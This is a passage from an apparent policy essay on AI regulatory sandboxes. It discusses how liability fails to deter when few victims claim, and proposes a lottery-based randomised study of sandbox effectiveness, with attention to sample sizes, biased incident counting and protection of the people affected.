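Liability deters a firm less when few victims claim. If only one wronged applicant in ten claims, the firm expects to pay 0.3 instead of 3 for the smaller harm. The bold tool is then worth about 11 to the firm even with testing and approval, so the firm builds it. This is a serious limit on liability for hiring tools, because rejected applicants rarely know why an employer turned them down. It is less serious for self-driving cars, where the victim usually knows who caused the injury.

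The EU's AI sandboxes have only part of this combination. Participants stay liable for harm, but firms choose whether to take part, and a bad result doesn't automatically prevent a release. The model therefore supports a stricter scheme than the EU's.

### Admission by lottery

A randomised study could show whether sandboxes make releases safer. It could use the lottery suggested earlier for choosing among qualified applicants. The winners would enter the sandbox, and the others would develop their products under the ordinary rules.

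Before the draw, researchers would have to publish which outcomes they planned to measure. Otherwise a sandbox that failed to reduce harm could be declared a success because its participants had raised more money. The main outcome could be the share of firms whose product develops a confirmed serious fault within two years. Other outcomes could be time to market, how quickly firms withdraw faulty products, and, for participants, the share of bad test results that led to a change.

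The study would need many firms. Suppose 30% of ordinary firms have a serious fault within two years and the sandbox cuts this to 15%. Researchers would need about 120 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 290 if the sandbox cut the share only to 20%.

No small country could run such a study alone. Agenda Kaupang counted 63 applications to Norway's sandbox over four rounds, with only six in the last. Ten larger authorities that each admitted 12 firms a year could fill the smaller study's sandbox group in one year, if at least twice as many firms qualified as there were places. The authorities would all have to use the same definition of a serious fault.

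Incidents would also be difficult to count fairly, because authorities know sandbox participants well and hear about more of their mistakes. Suppose serious faults occur at 30 of every 100 firms outside the sandbox and 15 of every 100 participants. If authorities learn of 40% of the faults outside the sandbox and 80% of the faults among participants, they will record 12 in each group. A sandbox that halved the number of faults would then appear to have had no effect. Independent auditors would therefore have to run the same checks on every product, without knowing which firms had been in the sandbox.

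The start date of the count also affects the comparison. If the two years start at the draw and participants spend the first six months testing, their products are on the market for only 18 months and would have about a quarter fewer incidents even if they were no safer. Researchers should report incidents per person affected as well as the total since the draw. They should also keep firms that never release a product in the totals, because the sandbox may do the most good when it leads a firm to abandon a dangerous tool.

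Firms that lose the draw have little reason to cooperate with two years of audits. Authorities could require every applicant to accept the audits, but some would then not apply. Free legal advice would be a more attractive offer, but it would make the two groups more alike. Researchers could add a third group that gets advice without a test. With 120 firms in each group, they could estimate how much of any benefit came from the live test.

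Choosing sandbox participants by lottery is easiest to defend when an authority has more qualified applicants than places and doesn't know whom the sandbox would help most. Many applicants would miss out anyway, and a lottery gives each the same chance. An authority that already suspects a product is dangerous shouldn't leave the product's supervision to chance, so it would have to deal with the firm that makes it outside the study.

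The people affected by the products are entitled to protection in both groups. If an auditor finds that a tool used by an ordinary firm unfairly rejects older applicants, the researchers should record the fault as an outcome and immediately tell the firm and the authority, rather than keep quiet for two years to preserve the comparison. This would make the ordinary group safer, so the study would probably understate the sandbox's benefits. Applicants in the live tests would still need the protections described earlier, including a real chance to refuse.

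The design works better for sandboxes that only give guidance than for those that suspend rules. A CV firm that loses the draw can still sell its tool, but a company like Doctronic could not let software authorise prescriptions without legal relief. In that case, researchers would have to draw lots among consenting patients instead of companies, give some AI renewals and others quick access to a doctor, and compare their health.
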